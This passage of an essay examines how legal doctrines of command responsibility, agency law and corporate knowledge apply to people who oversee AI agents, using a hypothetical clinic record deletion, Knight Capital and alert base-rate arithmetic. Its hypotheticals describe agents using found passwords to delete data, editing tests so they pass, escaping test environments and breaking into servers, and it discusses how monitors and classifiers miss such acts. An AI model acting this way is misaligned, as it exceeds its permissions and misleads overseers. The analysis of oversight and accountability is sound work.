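Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. The first is that a weapon can have knowledge in the legal sense, which the ICC's statute defines as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. A weapon that detects a target and carries code to destroy it would be "aware" of both. This reading would also count a smoke alarm as aware of fires, so few judges are likely to accept it.

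They prefer to treat the prohibited act itself as the crime, whatever the state of mind behind it. They note that commanders must step in before a crime is complete and need not know exactly who will commit it. They also argue that a commander who lets a mentally impaired soldier kill civilians remains responsible even though the law excuses the soldier. On their account, commanders are responsible for their own neglect of duty, whether or not the subordinate is guilty.

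The impaired soldier is a strong example, but it does not cover every case. Some war crimes require intention, such as intentionally directing attacks against civilians. A soldier who honestly mistakes a hospital for a barracks has not committed that crime. If the law dropped the mental element for machines, a commander could be liable for a machine's mistake that would not be a crime if a soldier made it. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that the commander must still have known, or been at fault for not knowing. That would be a coherent offence of careless supervision, but a new one. The legal scholar Guido Acquaviva, whom Scharf and Bazzy cite, has noted that the ICC's provision is designed for human subordinates and that autonomous weapons may therefore leave a gap in responsibility.

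Scharf and Bazzy's proposal for "digital subordinates" is meant to close that gap. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, systems that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. They adapt to software a commander's three traditional duties, which are to train subordinates, intervene against violations and discipline offenders. Training becomes design and testing, and intervention becomes real-time monitoring with the means to override the system. Discipline applies to the people behind the system, since the software cannot feel it. Scharf and Bazzy would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, each in charge of a different layer.

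Basing responsibility on influence stretches the idea of command a long way. A procurement officer who bought a system two years ago may have had great influence over what it does today but cannot prevent it, and Buchan and Tsagourias would say that no command relationship exists. Scharf and Bazzy answer that authority over these systems no longer runs through ranks alone, so responsibility should follow influence. That may be right as policy, but it gives up the requirement that commanders be able to prevent the act, which made command responsibility fair to them.

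Their argument also fits agents less well than its name suggests. They apply discipline to humans partly because the systems they discuss are not "making decisions autonomously". Lavender recommended targets for an officer to approve, whereas nobody approves the deletion when a coding agent deletes a database. Where software only advises, the person who approves the strike can be held responsible under ordinary rules, so it is unclear what the word "subordinate" adds.

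Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who knowingly contributed to an attack by an armed group. But Katanga helped people who shared a criminal purpose, which software does not have. Scharf and Bazzy defend their approach as more achievable than strict liability (liability without fault), which would require treaty changes that states are unlikely to agree on and would fit poorly with crimes that depend on moral blame. They add that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. These are reasons to want accessory liability, but a court would still have to find a crime that the humans assisted.

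Civilian inquiries can avoid the problem. Deleting a clinic's records by mistake would usually not be a crime even if a person did it. Instead of requiring a crime, a reviewer can require a harmful act that went beyond the agent's instructions or permissions. The test deletion qualifies on both counts. The company should set the limits before anything goes wrong, because otherwise any bad outcome will look like a violation.

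The duty to punish needs a similar substitute. The ICC's statute imposes a duty to "repress" crimes, and the *Bemba* trial judges read that word to include "restrain" and "keep or hold back". Buchan and Tsagourias apply this reading to a faulty weapon by requiring the commander to have it repaired, or to withdraw it until someone can fix it. This requirement works equally well for a database agent.

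### When the consequence is not prison

Most findings against an overseer will lead to something milder than a criminal sentence, and the fair threshold for a finding depends on its consequence. An internal report that results in a new rota can record that the lead should have read the channel, even if the lead had a decent excuse. Dismissal should require that the lead knew reading the channel was part of the job and that the company had not tolerated the same neglect from everyone else. In a claim for damages, courts generally ask whether an allegation is more likely than not to be true, a much lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

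A lower threshold for attributing knowledge to an overseer is easier to defend when the finding doesn't convict anyone of an atrocity, especially when it serves to repair a system or compensate a victim. Precise wording still matters, because a report that the lead *knowingly* let an agent destroy medical records could end a career. A reviewer who writes "knew or should have known" to avoid choosing between the two makes a serious accusation without committing to it.

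Civil law already has a closer counterpart to superior responsibility. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of United States law, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. "Agent" here means a person who acts for someone else and under their control, such as an employee. In a typical negligent supervision claim, the victim argues that an employer knew or should have known that an employee was dangerous and did too little about it. The tribunals ask a similar question about commanders.

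The first important difference is that the defendant is usually the employer, and a line manager seldom pays. The second is that the victim does not need to prove a crime, although some American courts require that the employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong. That requirement would cause trouble with software, because the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" as the *Restatement* uses the word. A claimant would do better to plead ordinary negligence, arguing that the company used a powerful tool carelessly.

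Agency law also generally deems an employer to know what an employee knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the employee's duties. The clinic could therefore argue that its supplier had notice of the test deletion through the team lead, without condemning the lead personally. Constructive knowledge is much easier to justify here than in a disciplinary hearing, because the supplier chose how many people to put in that channel and what else they had to do.

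European rules take a similar approach. Nannini and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for the security and privacy risks of highly autonomous agents they deploy. They also note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes producers strictly liable for defects. The directive would not help the clinic, because it compensates individuals and excludes data used professionally. But it shows that the law can compensate victims without first finding that an overseer was careless.

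### The overseer as a liability sponge

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems tend to absorb blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. Elish also uses the phrase "liability sponges" for operators in this position.

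One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks instead of shutting the reactor down. The newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

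The same thing can happen to the overseer of an AI system. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law who studies public authorities that use AI, warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without the understanding or time to influence them, which sets them up to fail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for the harm.

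Agents make oversight harder in at least two ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person cannot approve each action of an agent on a long task, which means that much of the overseer's work happens after the agent has acted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success. Training can then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. An overseer may therefore approve too readily because of how the agent was trained.

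Constructive knowledge can also make the overseer's working conditions seem irrelevant. A reviewer who finds ordinary carelessness can still consider the missing indicator or the 300 other alerts. But if the reviewer deems the overseer to have known about the danger, it seems not to matter that a better dashboard would have revealed it. A company could then easily protect itself by adding an employee to every alert channel and calling that person the overseer.

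The requirement of control only partly answers this objection, because it protects only people who could not have stopped the agent. Many overseers can stop an agent at any moment but do not know when they should, and an off switch gives them material ability in the tribunals' sense. Fink's chapter on the AI Act's oversight provision looks at the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. The overseer often controls only the first of these. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act gives providers a design duty and separately requires deployers to assign competent people.

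To test whether an overseer is being used as a sponge for blame, a reviewer can imagine a different competent person in the same job, with the same screen, training and workload. If that person would probably have missed the danger too, the finding should be against whoever designed the job. Under this test, the clinic's team lead is partly responsible, because the lead decided who read the channel and could have given it an owner. The other ten members had no such power, so an inquiry that blamed them for not reading the warning would be using them as sponges.

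The objection can also excuse too much. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, and some failure of design or management lies behind almost any accident. If such a failure always excused the person at the controls, a responder who turned off the pager to sleep would have a defence. It is usually better to make findings against several people than to search for a single culprit. Command responsibility allows for this, since more than one superior can have effective control over the same subordinates.

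### Whether heavier penalties would improve oversight

An employer might punish overseers who miss problems so that later ones look harder. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a person who checks an AI's work and chooses how much effort to make. The AI makes an error with probability *p*, and the person catches it with probability *q*, which rises with effort, so an error gets through with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The paper cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of sustaining effort can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate.

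A simplified version with penalties shows why. Suppose that a proper check takes effort that the overseer values at €5 and catches 80% of errors, and that the only reason to check is a penalty for each error that gets through. If the AI errs once in 100 actions, the penalty must exceed €625 to make checking worthwhile (5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8)). If it errs once in 100,000 actions, the penalty must exceed €625,000. Few employees could pay that, and the worst an employer can usually do is dismiss them. Real overseers also care about doing the job well, but the threat of punishment becomes less effective just as agents become reliable enough that people stop watching them.

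Fear may also lead overseers to make the agent ask permission for everything. In the model from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more decisions to a human improves safety up to a point and then reduces it, because an overloaded reviewer starts approving without looking. The paper stresses that this result follows from its assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

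*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) offers a more elaborate model, in which the "penalty ceiling" concerns contractual penalties that companies promise to their clients, not punishment of overseers. A client who buys AI-assisted expert work cannot tell whether anyone at the provider can catch and override errors. The provider can make its claim of effective oversight credible by promising to pay if the work fails. Because the client can prove only some failures, the promised sum must exceed the value of the work. If the work is worth €100,000 and the client can prove a failure half the time, the sum must be at least €200,000. The provider must also be able to pay it, and courts must be willing to enforce it.

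The ceiling is the largest multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. Bauer assumes that English judges would allow up to four times the loss if they saw a legitimate interest in preserving human oversight, and otherwise only the loss itself. He also assumes that they would recognise that interest only where such a promise could distinguish good providers from bad ones. The next expected multiple therefore depends on the current one. If the market now expects a multiple of *m*, the next expected multiple is 1 + 3*F*(*m*), where *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size could distinguish good providers from bad ones.

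With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is 1.77. Expectations rise to four above that point and fall to one below it. At one, no promise can certify oversight and, in the model, no provider has a reason to maintain it. If a withdrawal of insurance leaves providers able to pay only 1.5 times the value of the work for three periods, the ceiling falls to one and stays there after the insurance returns.

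So in this model, a ceiling harms oversight when it is too low, not too high. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has recognised the interest the model depends on. He also calculates that the harm cannot exceed the cost of drafting contracts that achieve the same thing another way.

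The model leaves out the individual overseer, including their pay, workload and fear of dismissal, so it cannot show whether punishing a team lead more severely would improve or worsen oversight. But it does give a reason to put large liabilities on the provider, which can buy insurance and hire a second person to read the alerts.

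## How to decide whether an alert or log entry gave notice

Before the clinic lost its records, its software supplier had received only one warning, a chat message about a deletion that harmed nobody. A reviewer has to decide whether that message gave notice, meaning information that makes a risk clear enough that someone must inquire or act. The reviewer can usefully ask five questions in order, drawn from the decisions of international judges, who never set them out as a checklist. Was the information available to this overseer? Did it concern these agents? Did it concern this kind of harm? Was it alarming enough? Had the same thing happened before without anyone correcting it?

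An alert or log entry gives notice on its own only if it passes the tests for availability, agents, kind of harm and alarm. An uncorrected earlier incident can add to the alarm but is not required. An item that passes shows that the overseer had reason to look further, but not that they knew of the danger.

### Was it available to this overseer?

Under the *Čelebići* appeal ruling, an unread report can give notice. According to the extracts that IRMCT publishes, the judges also accepted spoken information and did not require it to come through a formal monitoring system, so a colleague's remark in a corridor can give notice as much as an alert can.

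An American tribunal at Nuremberg dealt with unread reports in 1948, in the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals, usually called the Hostages case. List commanded the German forces in occupied Yugoslavia and Greece in 1941, when they shot thousands of civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks. He argued that he had not learned of many of the killings because he was away from the headquarters where the reports came in. According to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), the judges replied that reports to commanding generals "are made for their special benefit", and that a general who fails to read them, or who receives a plainly inadequate report and does not ask for more, cannot offer his own neglect as a defence.

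*The Hostages Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) reproduces the tribunal's rule on absence, which is useful for overseers who were on leave. A commander normally answers for events in his absence if they followed from his own orders or from a general policy he had set. He does not ordinarily answer for a decision that somebody else had to make in an emergency, unless he approved of it when he heard about it. Suppose the clinic's team lead was on holiday for all nine days. The agent ran every night under permissions that the lead had chosen, so the holiday would be a poor excuse for leaving the channel unread. It would be a much better excuse if a colleague had handed the agent the administrator's password while the lead was away.

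The reasoning in the Hostages case suggests that a searchable log usually isn't "in the possession of" an overseer in the same sense as a delivered alert, because that reasoning depends on a report having an intended reader. List's subordinates wrote their reports to inform their superiors and sent them to the place where he was supposed to read them. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) extends the rule from generals governing occupied territory to "any commander", but only for reports made specially for his benefit. Software writes a log mostly so that engineers can reconstruct a fault later, so permission to search it is more like having a key to an archive than having a report on one's desk.

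This supports the narrower reading of *Čelebići*, under which a stored entry gives notice only if the overseer's job included reading the log or something had pointed the overseer to the entry. A weekly summary with the line "1 permission exception, see log" would be enough, because the line is visibly incomplete and the Hostages rule requires a reader to ask for the rest.

A reviewer also needs evidence that the information reached this person. Trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal found it "difficult to accept" that Théoneste Bagosora, a senior defence ministry official, was not getting reports like those that United Nations peacekeepers received about targeted killings by soldiers. The appeal judges called this speculation, in a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces. In the clinic case, the fact that ten other people could see the warning does not prove that the lead could. The channel's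 member list for that date, together with a record that the message posted, would show whether the lead could see it. If the lead joined a day later and new members could not see old messages, the warning was not available to the lead.

### Was it about these agents?

Any official in Rwanda in the spring of 1994 knew that massacres were taking place. In the appeal of the mayor Ignace Bagilishema, the judges distinguished this general knowledge from information suggesting that his own subordinates might commit crimes. Only such information gives a superior reason to know. Augustin Ndindiliyimana, who led Rwanda's gendarmerie, later argued for a much narrower rule, under which a superior must have known of earlier crimes that would lead him to expect more from the particular subordinates at a given location. In the extracts from Case Matrix Network, the appeal judges repeat the *Bagilishema*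 distinction and do not adopt Ndindiliyimana's narrower rule.

News that AI agents sometimes misbehave is general information. Reading about the PocketOS deletion would not, by itself, put a team lead on notice about their own agents. It would come much closer to doing so if the lead's company ran the same coding agent with the same kind of access to the same cloud provider.

Copies of an agent are more alike than soldiers are. If the supplier runs one copy for each clinic, all with the same model, instructions and permissions, an alert about one copy gives notice about all the others. The alert is weaker evidence about an agent that uses the same model for a different job, such as answering customers' emails, because instructions and tools also affect what an agent does.

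The *Čelebići* judges went further and counted information about character. A commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may have reason to know even if nobody has reported a crime. The judges also cited a Red Cross commentary that includes the troops' level of training. Some of this applies fairly directly to AI agents. A lead who hears that an engineer swapped in an untested model version an hour before the nightly run has been warned, much like the commander who hears that his soldiers were drinking.

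Published test results are harder to classify. Suppose the developer of the model behind the clinic's agent had released a safety testing report stating that the model, when blocked, sometimes used passwords it came across. The argument for treating this as notice is quite strong. Every agent that runs on the model uses the same trained network, so the finding applies to each agent more directly than "some of the men drink" applies to any one soldier.

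On the other hand, a report of this kind may describe dozens of faults, most of them rare and many seen only under artificial conditions. If such a list counts as notice and every model comes with one, every overseer is always on notice of every listed fault, and the test no longer separates careful overseers from careless ones. Publishing a report also doesn't mean that the overseer received it.

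Whether the finding gives notice should depend on the overseer's job. Whoever chose the model and set its permissions should have read about its known faults, so the finding counts against that person if the test conditions resembled the real ones. For a team lead who inherited the agent, the finding is better treated as background that doesn't give notice on its own. But a lead who has read it has less excuse for dismissing an alert about a borrowed password.

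### Was it about this kind of harm?

Milorad Krnojelac, the prison director, had seen a guard beat a detainee, and detainees had told him about other beatings. The appeal judges held that information about beatings does not by itself give a superior reason to know about torture. Torture also requires a prohibited purpose, so he had reason to know of it only if some information, however general, pointed to beatings for such a purpose. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges took the same approach to genocide. They required proof that the superior knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's criminal intent, and said judges will usually infer this from the circumstances.

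One method is for a reviewer to identify which facts made the later harm serious, then check whether the earlier alert or log entry contained any hint of them. Reviewers need a method like this because workplaces have no list of offences with defined elements.

Suppose an agent is told to make a program pass its tests. It edits the tests so that they always pass, and a monitor raises an alert for cheating. Three weeks later the same agent breaks into another company's server to fetch a file it needs. The agent ignored a limit to reach its goal both times, but the later act was serious because it involved breaking into someone else's system, and nothing in the alert suggested the agent might do that. On the *Krnojelac* approach, the alert did not give notice of the intrusion.

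If the agent had instead cheated by escaping its restricted test environment and copying the answers from another machine on the company's network, the monitor might still have filed the alert under "cheating". But this time the alert would have included the more serious fact that the agent got into a computer it should not have used. Reviewers should read the body of an alert before relying on its category.

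A safety researcher might object that this draws the line in the wrong place, because cheating and intrusion can come from the same disposition to treat limits as obstacles. The *Čelebići* remarks about violent soldiers support that objection, since a soldier's temper also predicts crimes that nobody has yet described. The two rulings are compatible, though only just, because information can be vague about the details as long as it suggests the kind of harm that followed. A violent temper suggests future violence, and doctoring a test suggests more doctored work. Doctoring a test begins to suggest break-ins only if the overseer also knows that the agent has the tools and network access to attempt one.

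Hindsight can badly distort this step, because anyone who knows what harm followed will find a hint of it in the alert. It helps to have someone who hasn't heard about the harm write down, from the alert alone, what might go wrong next. For the clinic's warning, that person would probably write "it could delete something important", which is what happened. They would be unlikely to write "it could email pet owners' addresses to a stranger", so the warning would give much weaker notice of a leak.

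### Was it alarming enough?

Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. His trial judges accepted that, before his troops attacked the nearby position of Srđ, he had reason to know of a "real" and "not slight or remote" risk that they would again shell the Old Town unlawfully. But they held that he needed notice of a "substantial likelihood", which in their view he had only once the attack was under way. In 2008 the appeal judges ruled this an error of law. Information is alarming enough to give notice if it alerts the superior to a risk of crimes and justifies further inquiry, even if the risk is not a strong one.

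At first, crossing that threshold only requires the superior to find out more, so it is less demanding than it sounds. In the clinic case, the lead would have had to open the channel, read a few lines and ask an engineer how the agent got the password. Half an hour of questions would have been worthwhile even if the lead did not think a disaster was likely.

The tribunals dealt only with grave crimes, so they did not need to adjust the threshold for severity, but overseers of AI agents do. An overseer need not inquire into a 2% chance that an agent will misspell a pet's name, but should inquire into a 2% chance that it will erase 4,000 treatment histories. The number of runs also matters. A model that misuses passwords in one run out of 2,000 may look safe enough to someone testing it by hand, but a supplier that runs it once a night for each of 300 clinics should expect a misuse about once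 a week.

An alert or log entry can give notice even if nobody else has called the conduct dangerous. In Ferdinand Nahimana's case, the appeal judges thought it irrelevant that Rwanda's Ministry of Information had not described his radio station's broadcasts as criminal. A monitor's severity label should be treated similarly. An overseer with a long queue can reasonably use labels to decide what to read first, but once they have read that an agent used an administrator's password to delete files, a "low" label gives them little reason to say they lacked notice. How far frequent false alarms excuse an overseer for not reading entries at all is a separate question.

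The reviewer has to judge the alert as it looked when it arrived. The Hostages judges applied this principle to Lothar Rendulic, who destroyed housing, roads and ports across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected the Russians to pursue him. The Russians did not follow as far as he expected, and the destruction looked unnecessary in retrospect, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him at the time. The principle can also count against an overseer. The files in the clinic's first incident turned out to be a test copy. If the warning did not include that fact, a reader would have seen an agent deleting unknown files with a stolen key. The lead cannot rely on a reassuring fact that emerged only later.

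### Had it happened before without correction?

In the 2008 appeal in the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, a Bosnian army commander, the judges said that a superior's knowledge of his troops' past crimes and his failure to punish them do not alone prove that he knew they would offend again. Depending on the circumstances, these facts may be alarming enough to require him to inquire. Some sentences in the trial judgment suggested that they always are. The appeal judges said that this would be legally wrong, but they were satisfied that the trial judges had, on the whole, applied the right test.

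They also explained that leaving a crime unpunished raises the risk of new crimes, because subordinates are likely to take the superior's silence as acceptance or even encouragement. Most agents don't draw that conclusion from an unread chat channel. But if nobody has changed the model, the instructions or the permissions, whatever caused the first incident is still there and will probably cause another when similar conditions recur.

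Some agents come close to the human pattern because they keep notes between runs on what worked. If such an agent records that using the administrator's password completed the task, and nobody deletes the note, the lead has in effect taught it to use the password again by doing nothing.

A reviewer should therefore ask what changed between the two incidents. If the company replaced the model but left the password where it was, the earlier incident still counts heavily toward notice. If it withdrew the password and the agent later did damage by another route, the earlier incident counts for less, because someone had made a real attempt to fix the problem. In the clinic case, the agent had done this only once before, so there was no history of ignored incidents when the warning appeared. The warning still meets the other criteria. It was delivered to a channel the lead belonged to, it concerned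 the agent and the kind of harm at issue, and it was alarming enough to justify half an hour of questions.

### When one team saw it and another decided

Suppose the supplier's security analyst read the warning, and the next morning a product manager who knew nothing about it allowed the agent to run unattended. The analyst had notice but could not change the schedule. Neither person looks very blameworthy, although the company as a whole had all the information it needed.

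American courts have a theory for this, called collective knowledge, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted, and the bank was convicted on 31 counts.

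The bank objected that a jury could now convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The appeal judges thought the instruction was both proper and necessary, because large companies divide their work into small parts and, without such a rule, could always argue that no single employee had understood the whole.

The theory mattered less in that case than its reputation suggests. Adding up employees' knowledge could establish only what the bank knew. To convict, the jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee deliberately failed to file or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference". There was also good evidence against individuals. A teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff suspected that he was a bookmaker.

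The sharpest judicial criticism of pooling employees' knowledge came from another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2010). Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) had advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive materials while also working with companies that had a stake in the subject. Its contracts with the regulator required it to disclose conflicts of interest. The government sued for fraud, and the trial judge let the jury combine the knowledge of every employee. The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict because the jury could have found fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew about both the contract and the other business, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court called this "essentially negligence or mistake by another name".

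The judges held that compartmentalised companies could still be liable, however. A plaintiff who proves that a contractor's structure kept the contractor from learning the truth may be able to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, and either is enough under the fraud statute. The judges also upheld the finding that SAIC had breached its contract. They distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because the fraud statute already covered companies that insulate themselves from bad news, so courts didn't need a theory of pooled knowledge to hold those companies liable.

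The D.C. Circuit's approach is the better model for an inquiry into an AI agent. Pooling employees' knowledge makes a company sound more sinister than it was, because a company in which three people each held a harmless fact did not "know" anything alarming in the ordinary sense. It is more useful to ask why nobody put the facts together. If the supplier had no way to get a security alert to the person who set the agent's schedule, that is the company's failing, and the inquiry can say so without claiming that anyone knew all the facts.

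Pooling is even less defensible against an individual, because it is a theory about companies and the tribunals' tests concern what information one superior had. The product manager should be judged on the information that reached them. The analyst had notice but couldn't change the schedule. The analyst could have passed the warning on, however, and should answer for not doing so if that was part of the job.

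### Knight Capital's 97 emails

The closest documented parallel to an unread alert comes from Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker whose automated router sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, a technician installing new code on eight servers in July 2012 missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

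At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of unwanted ones. Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million. Even then, nobody used the emails to diagnose the fault. While searching for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly.

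The emails were available, since they had reached people's inboxes, and they named the right system. Whether they gave notice of the kind of harm is harder to decide, because "disabled" sounds reassuring and nothing in the quoted wording suggested runaway orders. An engineer who remembered that Power Peg had been out of use for nine years might have wondered why it was producing errors at all, and 97 errors in an hour and a half are alarming to someone who understands them. An executive copied on the same emails would have had much less to go on, so the same message can give notice to one recipient but not to another.

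The SEC did not have to decide this because it charged Knight under a rule that requires brokers to have reasonably designed risk controls. It found that a procedure for including these emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. It could criticise the firm for failing to use the messages without claiming that anyone knew what they meant. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

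Knight had also had a kind of warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It tightened the controls on that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The regulator criticised it for fixing only "the exact problem at hand". On the *Hadžihasanović* approach, the earlier loss would be relevant but hardly decisive, because a different system had failed for a different reason. It is stronger evidence of notice to the managers who chose the narrow fix than to the staff who received the emails.

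### Signals from weak to strong

Case Matrix Network's catalogue of circumstances that can put a commander on notice includes bloodstains, disappearances, a protest from an outsider and work finished despite too little labour. The last of these has a parallel in AI agents. An agent that completes a task its permissions should have prevented has probably found a way around them, and an overseer who sees only the good result still has to explain how the agent achieved it.

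The strongest evidence shows that a person actually knew, so there is no need to attribute knowledge to them. Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, visited a cell and asked a detainee why he was bleeding. His trial judges relied on such visits when they found that he actually knew about the cruelty there. Similarly, an overseer who types "why did it do that?" under an alert has shown that they read it.

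The ranking below is a proposal based on the cases, and it runs from weakest to strongest.

| Signal | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|
| News that agents at other companies have caused harm | It describes the general situation and says nothing about this overseer's agents. |
| An entry in a stored log that nothing pointed to | It may describe exactly the right conduct, but nobody sent it and the overseer had no occasion to open it. |
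| A developer's published finding that the model sometimes ignores limits | It concerns the same model, though perhaps under different conditions. It weighs more against whoever chose the model and set its permissions. |
| A task completed that the agent's permissions should have prevented | It raises an obvious question about this agent, but the permissions may simply have been wider than the overseer thought. |
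| A technical error message sent to a group and not marked as an alert | It is current, delivered and about the right system. Only some recipients could understand it. |
| An alert that names the agent and an act outside its limits, as in the clinic case | Any competent overseer can see the risk and the next step. |
| A specific complaint from an outsider whom the agent has affected | The agent has already reached someone else's property or data, and a person thought it serious enough to write. |
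| A second alert about the same act after nobody changed anything | The cause is still in place, and the overseer can no longer treat the first incident as a fluke. |
| A direct warning that the overseer answered | It proves awareness, so the reviewer has no need to deem the overseer to know. |

Several weak signals can together give notice, because the tribunals looked at a superior's information as a whole. A lead who has read the developer's finding and then sees the agent finish a job it should not have been able to do has good reason to open the log. But all the signals must have been available to the same person. If the finding reached one colleague and the odd result another, the reviewer returns to the question of why nobody put them together.

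## When there are too many alerts to read

The clinic's team lead had one warning to read in nine days. Overseers of busier systems may get a thousand alerts in a day, and one who misses the alert that mattered will usually say that nobody could have found it. Sometimes that is true. Even then, the volume of alerts may count against whoever decided how sensitive the monitor would be and how many people would read its output.

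### Why most alerts about rare harm are wrong

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. At five minutes each, the day's alerts take about 84 hours to read. One overseer who reads randomly chosen alerts for eight hours will get through 96 of them and find, on average, less than one of the 9 correct alerts.

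False alerts far outnumber correct ones because the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful, is low. A monitor that caught every harmful run would raise only one more correct alert, along with the same thousand false ones.

Even so, an alert raises the chance that a run is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. Finding one harmful run takes about nine hours of reading, which is worthwhile if harmful runs resemble the one that erased 4,000 animals' treatment records. The company therefore has good reason to have every alert read, although no single employee can read them all.

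The results are different when several monitors flag the same run. The figures below assume that each monitor has the same error rates and that their mistakes are independent.

| Monitors that flag the run | Harmful runs per day | Harmless runs per day | Chance that a flagged run is harmful | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Two, independently | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.5 hours |
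| Three, independently | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% | 37 minutes |

Independence is a strong assumption, because two monitors that run on the same model, or that both react to the same odd line in a transcript, will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor also flagged a fifth of the harmless runs that the first one flagged, the 45% would fall to about 4%. Ten copies of an alert that one rule produced from one event provide no more evidence than a single copy.

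In a system like this, a single low-grade alert is weak notice. It justifies a five-minute look if someone has time, but missing it does not show that the overseer ignored a danger. Two independent alerts on one run are strong notice, and an overseer who could have sorted the queue to put such runs first should have a reason for not doing so.

However, the 0.9% is an average, and the text of a particular alert can give an overseer much more information, as the clinic's warning did. The volume of alerts may explain why an overseer never opened such a message, but not why an overseer who opened it took no action.

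Whoever sets the monitor's threshold decides how much harm gets past it. Anthropic has published figures for the classifier that can replace approval prompts in Claude Code. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, a rough estimate because the test contained only 52 dangerous actions. Anthropic explains this tradeoff openly, and it may well be the right one, but users cannot catch the missed actions by paying closer attention, because those actions never reach them.

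### What people miss when almost everything is harmless

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to missing more targets when targets are rare.

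The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was showing them short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. In January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* still described the problem as "particularly stubborn".

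Why an overseer missed an alert matters for blame. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. People rarely choose to let their minds wander, and Sterz and colleagues discuss a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to oversee that a normal person could not help drifting off. They treat this as a problem of self-control, which they consider a condition of moral responsibility.

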